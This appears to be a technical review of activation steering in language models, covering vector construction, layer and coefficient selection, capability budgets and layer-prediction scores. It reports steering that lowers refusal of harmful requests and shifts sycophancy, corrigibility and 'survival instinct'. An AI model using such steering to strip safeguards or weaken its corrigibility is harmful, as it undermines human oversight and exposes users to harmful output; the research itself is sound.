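# Conditional and layer-wise activation steering: where and when to intervene in a language model, and what that changes

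## How activation steering works and what can be varied

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour while it runs, without changing its weights, the numbers set during training. It works on the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes from a prompt to produce the next word. Someone with access to the activations adds a vector to them, which changes the text the model generates. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) told Meta's Llama 2 Chat that people should eat only dessert and asked for its opinion. Adding a vector for sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user) produced a reply that called this a great idea, while subtracting the same vector produced one that declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

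The usual alternatives to activation steering are prompting, which changes the input text, and fine-tuning, which retrains the weights. Making a steering vector takes little compute. Panickssery and colleagues made one in less than five minutes on one GPU, while fine-tuning took ten minutes on two. A single number then strengthens, weakens or reverses the vector's effect. Users can also choose which layer to add the vector at, and whether to add it on every input or only on some.

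### The residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long vector, its embedding. In Llama 2 7B that vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, also called blocks, of which this model has 32. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, through several units called heads that work side by side. A small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position on its own. The layer adds whatever it computes to the vector it received:

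h(next) = h + layer(h)

This running vector is called the residual stream, and each token has its own. Steering papers commonly cite *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) for the idea. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. It converts the scores to probabilities, picks a token, and repeats the process for the next one. To steer a whole answer, an operator therefore usually repeats the intervention for each new token.

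Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, the final vector is a plain sum: the embedding plus the contribution of every layer. Suppose someone adds a vector αv after layer k of a model with n layers. Then

steered final vector = unsteered final vector + αv + (changes in what layers k+1 to n contribute)

The term αv is the direct effect of the push, and it stays in the sum through to the output. The bracket is the indirect effect, which arises because every later layer now receives a different input. Those layers may add to the push, leave it unchanged or cancel it.

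### Building a vector from contrasting examples

The recipe of Panickssery and colleagues, contrastive activation addition or CAA, starts from questions with two possible answers. One question tells the model that its makers would like it to use more slang, and asks whether it consents to the change. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. To build a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, the researchers run the model twice on each question, once with the letter of the corrigible answer at the end and once with the other letter. They record the residual stream at the position of that letter, at a chosen layer, and average the differences:

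v = (1/N) Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here N is the number of questions, a⁺ is the activation for the answer that shows the behaviour, and a⁻ is the activation for its opposite. The two runs differ only in the last letter, so the subtraction removes most of what the question contributed to the activations. The difference between the letters A and B remains within each pair, but it cancels in the average if the answer showing the behaviour is labelled A about as often as B. Averaging hundreds of varied pairs also leaves less noise in the vector than using a single pair would.

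The other common method uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, collect activations for positive and negative examples at one layer, subtract the midpoint between the two groups, stack the results in alternating positive and negative rows, and keep the first principal component. If the behaviour is the largest difference among the rows, this component lies along the line between the two groups. They repeat the procedure at every layer they use, since the same behaviour can lie along different directions at different layers.

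Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, run PCA on the differences between paired activations. For processes such as lying or honesty, they first flip the sign of every other difference. Otherwise, if all the differences pointed the same way, PCA's first step of subtracting the mean would remove the direction they share.

The sign and length of a principal component are arbitrary, so the operator has to work out from examples which direction increases the behaviour and set the vector's size separately. A mean difference already has a sign and a length, and it seems to steer at least as well. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of vector on three models with eight or nine billion parameters. On its emotion and personality benchmarks, the mean difference beat a leading-component direction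 in every model, by 0.5 to 6.4 points out of 100.

A mean difference captures everything that differs systematically between the two sets of examples, including unwanted differences. Xenos and colleagues tested a close variant of it on examples of which about 90% came from one cluster of topics. The resulting vector pointed largely along the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 would mean the same direction), and its steering score fell by 46%. A disappointing result at some layer can therefore be due to the vector rather than the layer.

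### The addition, and the choices it leaves open

Once a vector exists, the intervention fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen place, v is the steering vector, and α is the coefficient that sets the sign and size of the intervention. The operator chooses nearly everything else.

The most obvious thing to vary is the layer where the vector is added. Operators normally take the vector from that same layer. They can also steer several layers at once, usually with a different vector for each. For example, when Lee and colleagues describe steering layers 15 to 20, they mean using six different vectors. Separately, operators can choose whether to add the vector to the tokens of the prompt, to those of the answer, or to only a few of either.

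Steering also doesn't have to change every dimension. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this on the outputs of attention heads in LLaMA-7B, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Unsteered, the model scored 30.5% on a measure that combines truthfulness and informativeness. Shifting all the heads raised this to 35.4%, but shifting only some dimensions raised it further. Choosing the individual dimensions that looked most relevant gave 39.2%, but nearly doubled the model's prediction loss on ordinary web text, from 2.16 to 4.01. Choosing the same number of dimensions as whole heads gave 42.3%, with a loss of 2.41. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, points to a newer method, GAPS, which switches single dimensions on and off and reportedly gives a better trade-off between behaviour and ability.

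A small steering coefficient may have no effect. Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients lowered the quality of free-form text, as judged by both human readers and the model they used as a grader, so they kept to a narrower range.

The last choice is whether to steer on a given input. Simply adding a vector steers the model on every input. When Lee and colleagues added a refusal vector to a small Qwen model, it refused a request to name two countries that use the euro. They instead add the vector only when a second direction, the condition vector, detects the kind of prompt that should trigger it.

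### How the first methods chose

Four methods that shaped the field appeared between June and December 2023. The earliest was inference-time intervention. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier, or probe, on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. They then picked the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted the output of each by α·σ·θ, where θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α is 15. For θ they used the difference between the mean activations for true and false answers, in preference to the probe's direction, which had raised the combined score only to 34.8%. The same shift applies at every generated token for every question, so an operator can build it permanently into the model's bias terms. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions, the combined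 score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Activation addition followed in August. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a vector from a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Their algorithm takes the layer, coefficient and token position as inputs, and adds the vector at only some positions of the prompt. The method needs no training, so it is quick to try, but the vector depends entirely on that one pair of prompts.

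Two months later, Zou and colleagues named the wider programme representation engineering and treated addition as one of three operations. The second, R′ = R + sign(Rᵀv)v, where R is the activation, pushes the activation further in whichever direction along v it already points. The third, projection, removes the part of the activation that lies along v. They also noted that any fixed vector has the drawback of pushing in the same direction regardless of the input. Their alternative, the contrast vector, is computed for each input by running it under two opposed prompts and taking the difference between the activations. They found this considerably stronger, but it requires more computation. When they edited several layers, changing an early layer altered the later ones and made the precomputed vectors less effective, so they started from the earliest layer and recomputed the vector at each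 step.

CAA closed the year with the simplest arrangement: one vector, one layer, and every token position after the user's prompt.

These methods intervened at the same place for every input, even when the steering direction depended on the input, as with contrast vectors. Activation addition and CAA used one layer for all inputs, and the other two used one set of heads or layers. In 2026, Xenos and colleagues still steered at one fixed layer per model, layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in both Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

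### Why depth could matter

In a common sketch of a transformer, early layers work on the tokens themselves, middle layers hold more abstract features, and late layers prepare the output. The boundaries are blurry and differ between models, but some measurements fit this sketch. Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations of their contrasting examples in two dimensions. The points always separated by answer letter, but they began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way through the layers, often quite suddenly. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, the split was missing at layer 9 and visible at layer 10. This suggests that a vector taken from the lower layers would contain less information about refusal, although those layers may hold some that a two-dimensional plot misses.

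Models differ in their number of layers, so comparisons between them often use fractional depth. Raj defines this as ℓ/(L − 1) for layer ℓ of a model with L layers, counting from zero, so the first layer is at 0 and the last is at 1. In a 32-layer model, layer 10 is at about 0.32.

For the upper part of the stack, the usual instrument is the logit lens. The residual stream has the same width at every layer, so an observer can take it at a middle layer, apply the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and read off the token that the model would predict if it stopped there:

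logits at layer ℓ = W · norm(h at layer ℓ)

where W is the output matrix. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied the lens to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, on five kinds of task that included small sums, capital cities and the days of the week. At layers 0 to 15 the lens never gave the right answer. Right answers emerged sharply between layers 18 and 24, at fractional depths of 0.72 to 0.96. Yet a small trained network could recover the next item of a sequence from layer 5 with 91% accuracy. Such a network may do some of the computing itself, but the result suggests that much of the information was there early, in a form that the output matrix could not use.

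When the logit lens gives nothing interpretable at a middle layer, the layer may still store a prediction in another format. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that the logit lens gives nothing interpretable before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B, while the tuned lens, a version with a trained correction, gives interpretable predictions there. In Billa's comparisons, the tuned lens moved the point of emergence two to five layers earlier, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

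### Compensation by later layers

The depth of the intervention also determines how many layers come after it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how later layers respond when an earlier component is disabled. They ran a seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They disabled one layer component at a time, replacing the component's output with what it had produced on other prompts, and used the logit lens to measure how much each remaining component raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred token.

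"The Hydra Effect" reports that disabling an attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. In one example, disabling layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20. Late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Disabling an early layer had a large total effect, almost all of it through later layers, while disabling a very late layer had only a direct effect.

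These experiments removed part of what the model had computed, whereas steering adds something new. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to steering because it also tests amplification. In five of the seven model families it examined, each layer tends to reverse part of the previous layer's contribution. The cosine similarity between neighbouring contributions averages about −0.2, and the pattern is clearest in the first two-thirds of the layers. When the researchers scaled one layer's contribution up to as much as double, the next layer's reversal grew roughly in proportion. The next layer fully cancels a change along some directions but increases it by about half along others.

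A steering vector may not meet the same resistance, because the perturbation in these tests was the layer's own output, which a vector built from contrasting examples need not resemble. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may have to exceed the correction before it has an effect, but they did not test this. If they are right, the same steering could work well at one layer and poorly at another because of what the next layer does to that direction. Turner and colleagues' findings about depth may also not carry over to newer models, because they compared layers on GPT-2-XL, and GPT-2 is one of the two families without the pattern.

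### Relative strength

A further complication in comparing layers is that the residual stream does not have the same length everywhere. The model normalises the stream before reading its output from it, which divides the vector by its own size, so a push counts for less when the stream around it is longer. What matters is the size of the push beside what is already there. Raj measures this as

η = |α|·m/r

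where m is the length of the steering vector and r is the average length of the unsteered residual stream at the same layer. This ratio, η, is the relative strength. Raj also rescales the vectors for different behaviours to a common length m within each layer, so that a given coefficient means the same dose for sycophancy as for refusal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a steering vector has length m = 4 and the coefficient α is 1. At a layer where the residual stream has length r = 20, η is 4/20, or 20%. At a layer where r = 100, η is 4%. To get 20% there too, the operator would have to raise α to 5, since α = η·r/m = 0.20 × 100/4. In a real model, both m and r change with depth.

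Li and colleagues measured steering strength in standard deviations of each attention head's activations, and Xenos and colleagues set it as a fraction of the length of each token's vector. Equal strength on these measures doesn't guarantee an equal effect, because the effect also depends on the direction of the steering vector and on how later layers respond to it.

Many comparisons of layers hold the raw coefficient α fixed. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, looked for the best layer by steering at each one with coefficients of −1 and 1. A layer can then do best either because it is a good place to intervene or because the residual stream there has a small norm, which makes the push relatively large. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter has to adjust α at each layer so that η, the relative size of the push, stays the same.

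## Choosing one layer and one strength by testing

Most people who steer a model choose the layer and the coefficient by measuring the behaviour at many settings and keeping the one with the largest effect. In a large search, the best setting often scores well partly by luck on the examples used to choose it. A setting that changes the target behaviour a lot may also make the model worse at other things. Raj built a procedure that checks for both problems and ran it on four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

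### Scanning the layers

Raj uses CAA to increase and decrease seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and survival instinct (here, favouring the model's own continued operation). Raj splits each behaviour's two-choice questions into three parts, one to build the vectors, one to choose the settings (the validation set) and one to test the final choice. For sycophancy, these parts have 900, 300 and 300 questions. Corrigibility has the fewest questions, with 204, 68 and 68.

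The score for a behaviour is the probability the model gives to the answer that shows it. If z⁺ is the logit of that answer and z⁻ the logit of the other one, then for each question

π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

B(α, ℓ) is the average of π over the validation questions while the vector acts at layer ℓ with coefficient α. The change from the unsteered model is

ΔB(α, ℓ) = B(α, ℓ) − B(0, ℓ)

If the average probability rises from 0.50 to 0.62, ΔB is 0.12. ΔB can be large even if few of the model's most probable answers change, because it measures the change in probability.

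The search then has two stages. In the first, Raj steers at every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1 and finds the layer where B(+1, ℓ) − B(−1, ℓ) is largest. In the second, Raj takes the nine layers centred on that one and tries nine coefficients at each, from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Each layer gets credit for its best result in either direction:

G⁺(ℓ) = the largest ΔB(α, ℓ) for any α > 0

G⁻(ℓ) = the largest −ΔB(α, ℓ) for any α < 0

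The search selects the layer with the highest G⁺ + G⁻. In a 32-layer model, it tests 118 steered settings per behaviour if the second stage reuses results from the first. Testing every nonzero coefficient at every layer would require 256.

The first stage compares layers at the same raw coefficient, not the same relative strength. The second stage partly corrects for this, because each layer can reach its best effect at a different coefficient. But it leaves out layers outside the window, even those that would have done well with a larger coefficient.

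### The layers this finds

In each model, the chosen layers fall within a narrow range. Raj numbers layers from zero. The first three models have 32 layers, and Qwen2.5 has 28.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 12 | 16 | 13 | 18 |
| Refusal | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Hallucination | 13 | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Corrigibility | 13 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| Survival instinct | 11 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
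| Preference for immediate reward | 13 | 12 | 13 | 18 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 13 | 13 | 13 | 17 |
| Range of fractional depth | 0.35–0.42 | 0.39–0.52 | 0.42–0.48 | 0.63–0.70 |

The best layer depends more on the model than on the behaviour. A layer that works for one behaviour is therefore a reasonable place to start the search for another behaviour in the same model. Carrying a layer over to a different model is riskier, even after adjusting for depth. Layer 13 of Llama 2 is at a fractional depth of 0.42, which corresponds to layer 11 in Qwen2.5, six layers before the earliest layer the search chose there. The experiment included only one Qwen model, so it's unclear whether steering works best at later layers across the whole family.

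### Setting the strength under a capability budget

Raj checks for damage to other abilities only after fixing the layer. Raj runs about 1,400 to 1,500 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without steering. MMLU tests academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge has science questions, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage.

Let ΔA_k(α) be the change in accuracy on benchmark k. A different sample of questions would give a slightly different change, so Raj computes a 95% confidence interval by resampling the questions 10,000 times, and uses its lower end, L_k(α). The capability margin is the worst of the three:

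C(α) = the smallest L_k(α) over the three benchmarks

A coefficient α is allowed under a budget ε if C(α) ≥ −ε. Raj tries budgets of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points, and for each direction of steering picks the allowed coefficient with the largest gain. Gain is ΔB when the aim is to increase the behaviour and −ΔB when the aim is to reduce it. Zero is always allowed, so the result can be not to steer. Raj calls the trade-off between gain and permitted loss the behaviour–capability frontier.

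Suppose a coefficient of 1.5 has lower ends of −2.4 points on MMLU, −1.9 on ARC-Challenge and −2.9 on HellaSwag. The margin is the lowest of these, −2.9, so the setting is allowed under a budget of 3 points but not 1. The benchmark that set the limit was often MMLU for Llama 3.1 and often HellaSwag for the other three models, so a budget based on only one benchmark would have allowed settings that another ruled out.

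Using the lower end of the interval makes a tight budget very strict. Suppose steering turns 30 right answers out of 1,500 into wrong ones and 30 wrong answers into right ones. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the lower end is about 1 point below zero, which is the limit of the smallest budget. Raj acknowledges that results with the 1-point budget may reflect this caution as much as real damage.

### Testing the frozen settings again

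Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases at each budget. In each case, Raj fixed the chosen layer and coefficient and tested them on new questions, with no second attempt if they failed. A nonzero setting passes if the 95% interval for its gain on the test questions is entirely above zero and the setting stays within the budget on a new set of questions from all three benchmarks.

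At a budget of 1 point, the procedure selected no steering in 32 of the 56 cases. Of the 24 nonzero settings, 23 kept their effect on behaviour, but only 9 stayed within the budget, and those 9 (37.5%) met both conditions. At 3 points, there were 55 nonzero settings, of which 48 kept their effect, 44 stayed within the budget and 40 (72.7%) did both. At 5 points, 43 of 56 settings (76.8%) did both. The procedure therefore produced a confirmed, usable setting in 16% of all 56 cases at 1 point, 71% at 3 points and 77% at 5 points.

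The search barely inflated the measured behavioural effects. The procedure chose 109 different nonzero settings across all budgets, and their mean gain was 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the test questions. Luck on the validation set is therefore a minor problem for a search of this size, at least for two-choice questions of the same kind.

The capability results held up less well. One likely reason is that the procedure picks the strongest setting that passes, which tends to be close to the limit. Some of these settings will have passed by luck and then fail on new questions. The results also differ between models, though the numbers of settings are small. At the 1-point limit, 4 of Mistral's 5 nonzero settings held up and none of Llama 2's 3 did. At the 3-point limit, Mistral had the lowest survival rate (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 the highest (12 of 14).

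### Random controls

A vector can raise the score without carrying anything specific to the behaviour. For example, if a model rarely gives the sycophantic answer, a vector that only disrupts the model could move its probabilities towards 50–50, which would count as a gain in sycophancy. Raj therefore compared each of the 109 settings with 60 random directions at the same layer, 20 of each of three kinds.

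- **Equal length.** These are random vectors as long as the CAA vector. They test whether any push of that size would do.
- **Shuffled labels.** Raj rebuilds the vector from the same examples, but swaps the positive and negative answer in each pair with a probability of one half. This tests whether the gain could come from the examples or the way of processing them, regardless of which answer shows the behaviour.
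- **Equal disruption.** Raj scales a random vector until it changes the model's next-token probabilities on 48 unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector does. The measure is KL divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and the match has to be within 10%. This tests whether general disruption explains the gain.

The average gain was close to zero for all three kinds, compared with 0.124 for CAA, so size, processing and general disruption don't explain the average effect.

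Results for individual settings are less clear-cut. The CAA vector beat the 97.5th percentile of the equal-length vectors in 105 of 109 settings and that of the equal-disruption vectors in 92, but it beat that of the shuffled vectors in only 79, including 17 of 32 in Llama 3.1. Shuffled vectors are probably harder to beat because the random swaps rarely balance out exactly, which leaves a trace of the real direction with a random sign, and Raj then rescales the vector to full length. Because each comparison uses only 20 directions, Raj treats these percentiles as descriptive, not as a significance test.

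These controls all use the layer the search had already chosen. They are good evidence that the direction matters at that layer, but they don't test whether another layer would have worked better.

### What the budget missed

Raj then tested the settings chosen at 3 points on abilities that the budget did not cover. On GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, accuracy fell by 10.24 percentage points on average. This test used only 64 problems, so the individual results are noisy, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. On Wikipedia text from WikiText-2, perplexity, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting the next token, rose by 6.63% on average.

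Both losses tended to grow with the relative strength η, with a rank correlation of 0.82 for the increase in prediction loss on WikiText-2 and 0.57 for the fall on GSM8K. Maths suffered more than the benchmarks in the budget, probably because those benchmarks ask the model to choose between given answers, whereas a word problem takes many steps, the vector acts on every token, and one mistake can make the later steps wrong. An operator who cares about reasoning should include a reasoning test in the budget.

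Free-form answers were the other weak point. Raj gave the steered models 24 open prompts for each of three behaviours. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 4 without being told which ones came from steered models, but nobody checked its ratings against human ratings.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
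| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions. The vector could reduce refusal but not increase it, and hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered. In Llama 3.1, steered answers did not finish within the 4,096-token limit on 7 of 24 prompts when steering against refusal and on 5 of 24 when steering towards hallucination. Raj left those prompts out of the ratings.

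Changing the topic seems to have been less of a problem than changing the format. The same hallucination settings moved the model's choices in the intended direction on two-choice questions from TruthfulQA in 7 of 8 cases. For sycophancy, Raj built vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other subject. The effect was in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but was typically less than half as large as on the original subject.

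These results also affect the choice of layer, since Raj chose every layer on two-choice questions and a different one might work better for free text. *AmbiSteer* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring free-form answers during the layer scan. It steers vision-language models to acknowledge when a question is ambiguous, and measures how often they ask for clarification or list the possible readings. It otherwise follows a similar order to Raj's, scanning layers at coefficients of 1 and −1 and then searching for the best coefficient separately. But it averages the scan over all its models and datasets, which gives layer 21 for all of them. The best layers for Raj's models were far apart, so such an average could easily miss the best layer for a particular model.

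### Searching for the layer and the strength together

The main limitation of Raj's design for studying layers is that the budget applies only to the coefficient, after the layer has been chosen. A layer with slightly less effect but much less damage is therefore rejected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that layer 13 reaches a gain of 0.20 with a capability margin of −4 points, while layer 15 reaches 0.18 with a margin of −2. An operator who judges on behaviour alone picks layer 13. To meet a 3-point budget, the operator then has to lower the coefficient there, perhaps reducing the gain to 0.10, even though layer 15 would have given 0.18 within the budget. Choosing the layer before applying the budget could explain some of the 32 cases in which the 1-point budget left no steering at all, but the published results don't show how many. Finding out would require running the three benchmarks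 at all nine layers of the window instead of one, which is nine times as many capability tests.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) chooses the layer and coefficient together. It tries coefficients from 1 to 5 at layers 16 and 20, testing each combination on five questions. Among the combinations with an average coherence score of at least 75, it keeps the one that expresses the desired trait most strongly, then refines the coefficient in steps of 0.1. This search can select a layer because the text stays coherent at a higher coefficient there. Five questions is a small sample, and coherent text can still contain worse reasoning.

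Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) run a larger joint search in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark that mainly measures the side effects of steering. They try every second layer between about 25% and 80% of the model's depth, and for methods that add a vector they also try whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. They discard any combination that changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1, then choose the best remaining one.

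Siu and colleagues also ran the search without this filter, which limits disruption. One of their methods, LAT, is a version of Zou and colleagues' PCA on paired differences, with the pairs drawn at random. When they used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting a text it had been given, removing the filter moved the best layer from 10 to 20 and raised the validation score from 0.433 to 0.647. For CAA in the same model, the filter made no difference to the layer for any of the five targets. The filter therefore changes the chosen layer in some cases but not others, and an operator can't tell which without trying.

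### Choosing a window by its causal effect

Researchers can also use a layer sweep to choose a group of neighbouring layers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose a five-layer window in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of three concepts: deception, sycophancy and high stakes (situations that could have serious consequences).

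They score each layer by how much steering there changes the model's judgement of a transcript. For deception, the model reads a dialogue and answers YES or NO to whether the assistant in it was deceptive. Let PD be the probability of YES minus the probability of NO. PD⁻ is the average for honest dialogues, PD⁺ the average for deceptive ones, and PD* the average for honest dialogues when the vector acts on their tokens. The normalised indirect effect is

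NIE = (PD* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

An NIE of 0 means steering changed nothing, and 1 means the model judges honest dialogues as it normally judges deceptive ones. Bajwa and Poesio scale the vector at each layer so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average activation for one class exactly onto the average for the other. This adapts the steering strength to each layer, which avoids the problem of a fixed raw coefficient. They then steer one layer at a time and choose the five consecutive layers with the highest total NIE.

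The windows were layers 11 to 15 for deception and layers 6 to 10 for high stakes and sycophancy. For the latter two, the window is about ten layers earlier than the layer where a classifier best detected the concept. Adding up the effects of single layers assumes that they don't interfere when all five layers are steered together, which is doubtful because later layers respond to changes in earlier ones.

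A more serious weakness is that NIE measures how the model judges a text, which can differ from what it writes. On new types of data, steering towards deception or high stakes raised NIE but hardly changed the model's own answers, as rated by another language model. With sycophancy, the two measures moved in opposite directions. On arithmetic questions, the mean-difference vector at a coefficient of 1 gave an NIE of −0.92, while the sycophancy rating rose from about 1 to 9.42 out of 10, with a large loss of coherence. Someone selecting layers by NIE alone could reject a setting that strongly affects behaviour or accept one that barely does.

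Raj's layer for sycophancy in the same model was 16, well outside the window of 6 to 10. Raj's questions are about opinions, while Bajwa and Poesio use factual claims by a user who says they are a professor. The two experiments also use different measures, so it's hard to say which difference explains the gap.

### Different methods choose different layers

The results of Siu and colleagues allow a broader comparison, because they searched for the best layer with five methods on the same models and targets. Besides CAA and LAT, they used PCA and two methods, DIM and ACE, that remove a direction from the activations instead of adding one. These are the layers that the search chose in Llama-3.1-8B, with the filter on:

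| Target | CAA | PCA | LAT | DIM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal of harmful requests | 14 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| Less explicit bias | 8 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 18 |
| Less implicit bias | 16 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Fewer contradictions of a given text | 12 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fewer invented facts | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 24 |

For invented facts, the choices run from layer 8 to layer 24, the first and last layers in the search. Some of this disagreement arises because the methods use the chosen layer differently. CAA and PCA add a vector at that layer only, while LAT adds one at every searched layer up to it. DIM takes its direction from the chosen layer but removes that direction throughout the network. The choices for CAA and PCA are never more than four layers apart in this model, but the gap reaches eight in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.

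Another part is probably noise. On invented facts, CAA at layer 16 and ACE at layer 24 both had a validation score equivalent to 23 right answers out of 200, so a handful of questions could have changed either choice. When Siu and colleagues used CAA to reduce refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, the best setting got the model to comply with only about 1% of harmful requests. The search still selected layer 11, but that choice means little because steering barely worked at any layer.

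The way an experimenter scales the vectors can also change which layer tests best. Siu and colleagues, using CAA on Qwen2.5-7B, chose layer 7 for contradictions of a given text, whereas Raj chose layer 18 for hallucination in the same model. The two studies used different questions, but they also scaled their vectors differently. Siu and colleagues give every vector a length of 1 and stop at a coefficient of 3, so their largest steering vector has the same length at every layer and is relatively weak where the residual stream is long. Raj's vectors keep the average length of the CAA vectors at each layer. A best layer is therefore hard to reuse without knowing the method, scaling and range of coefficients used to find it.

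In some models, steering may not work at any layer. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and task vectors, which try to replace worked examples in a prompt with a single vector, on up to 36 models and simple tasks such as naming a country's capital or translating a word. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models did not respond at any layer. In only 52% of the combinations of model and task did function vectors reach 90% of the accuracy that five worked examples give, even after a search over layers, strengths and the number of attention heads that make up the vector. These methods transfer a task, not a behaviour such as refusal, so the figure may not carry over to CAA. But a sweep always produces a best layer, even when steering works at none of them, so its result should always be reported with the unsteered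 score.

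## Predicting a good layer before steering

A layer sweep takes many more runs if an operator wants to steer several layers together. A 32-layer model has 4,960 possible sets of three. Researchers have therefore looked for scores that rank the layers in advance, using only activations from the unsteered model. Three of the four scores below use the kind of contrasting examples already needed to build the steering vector, so they add little work.

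### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa predicts where steering will work from the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer. The operator collects prompts about one concept, each with a single correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of" with the answer "France". At each layer, the operator applies the lens to every prompt and counts how often the correct token gets the highest score in the whole vocabulary:

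A_lin(ℓ) = (prompts where the lens gives the right token at layer ℓ) / (all prompts)

A_lin is the fraction of prompts on which the lens is right, so 41 correct out of 100 gives an A_lin of 0.41. The recommended layer is the one with the highest A_lin. Billa estimates that finding it this way takes about 30 times less compute than a full sweep in a 32-layer model.

The reasoning behind it is that the model's readout is roughly linear. If C stands for the final normalisation followed by the output matrix, and d is the steering vector, then

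C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering should make a token more likely if C(d) gives it a high score. A high A_lin suggests that the layer already stores the concept in the form the output matrix uses. The approximation ignores how later layers change the effect of steering, so it is most plausible near the end of the network.

The Profile adds a second measurement to A_lin. Billa trains a small network at each layer to recover the same token and calls its accuracy A_mlp. (A third component measures how sensitive the output is to small random changes at that layer.) Together, A_lin and A_mlp define three regimes:

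- **A_mlp is low.** The layer doesn't hold the concept yet, and Billa expects no steering method to work there.
- **A_mlp is high but A_lin is low.** The layer holds the concept in a form that the output matrix can't use. A mean-difference vector should fail, though a more complex method might succeed.
- **A_lin is high.** A mean-difference vector should work.

Arithmetic in Gemma-2-2B shows the change from the second regime to the third. At layer 18, the small network recovers 88% of the answers and the lens recovers none. At layer 23, the lens alone recovers 69% of them.

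Billa tested whether the score predicts which concepts can be steered by building 25 families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe and Asia. The families share a standard format because an earlier comparison of differently built families had given a correlation of only 0.18. For each family, Billa computed a mean-difference vector from the two groups of prompts, added it to the model's activations on prompts with the other answer, and measured ΔP, the rise in the target answer's probability.

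Across 23 or 24 families per model, the rank correlation between a family's highest A_lin and its largest ΔP was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. These correlations are high partly because some families have values close to zero on both measures. Among the 9 to 14 families per model with a peak A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, but 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. A peak below 0.05 is therefore a good reason to expect steering to fail, while a higher peak is weaker evidence that it will work. For example, the family for whether a number is odd or even had a peak of 0.27 in Gemma-2-2B, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. In that case, C(d) ranked the word "odd" below more than 13,000 other tokens.

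Choosing a layer for a given concept is a different problem, and the evidence there is weaker. On five broader families in Gemma-2-2B, the pooled rank correlation between A_lin and ΔP across layers was 0.78. But A_lin and ΔP both rise with depth, so they would correlate even if A_lin only indicated how late a layer is. After controlling for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, though this is a linear correlation and so not quite comparable with the first figure. For geography alone, the controlled correlation was 0.37, which is not statistically clear. The control also removes only a linear trend, but A_lin stays at zero for most of the network and then rises sharply, so some effect of depth may remain.

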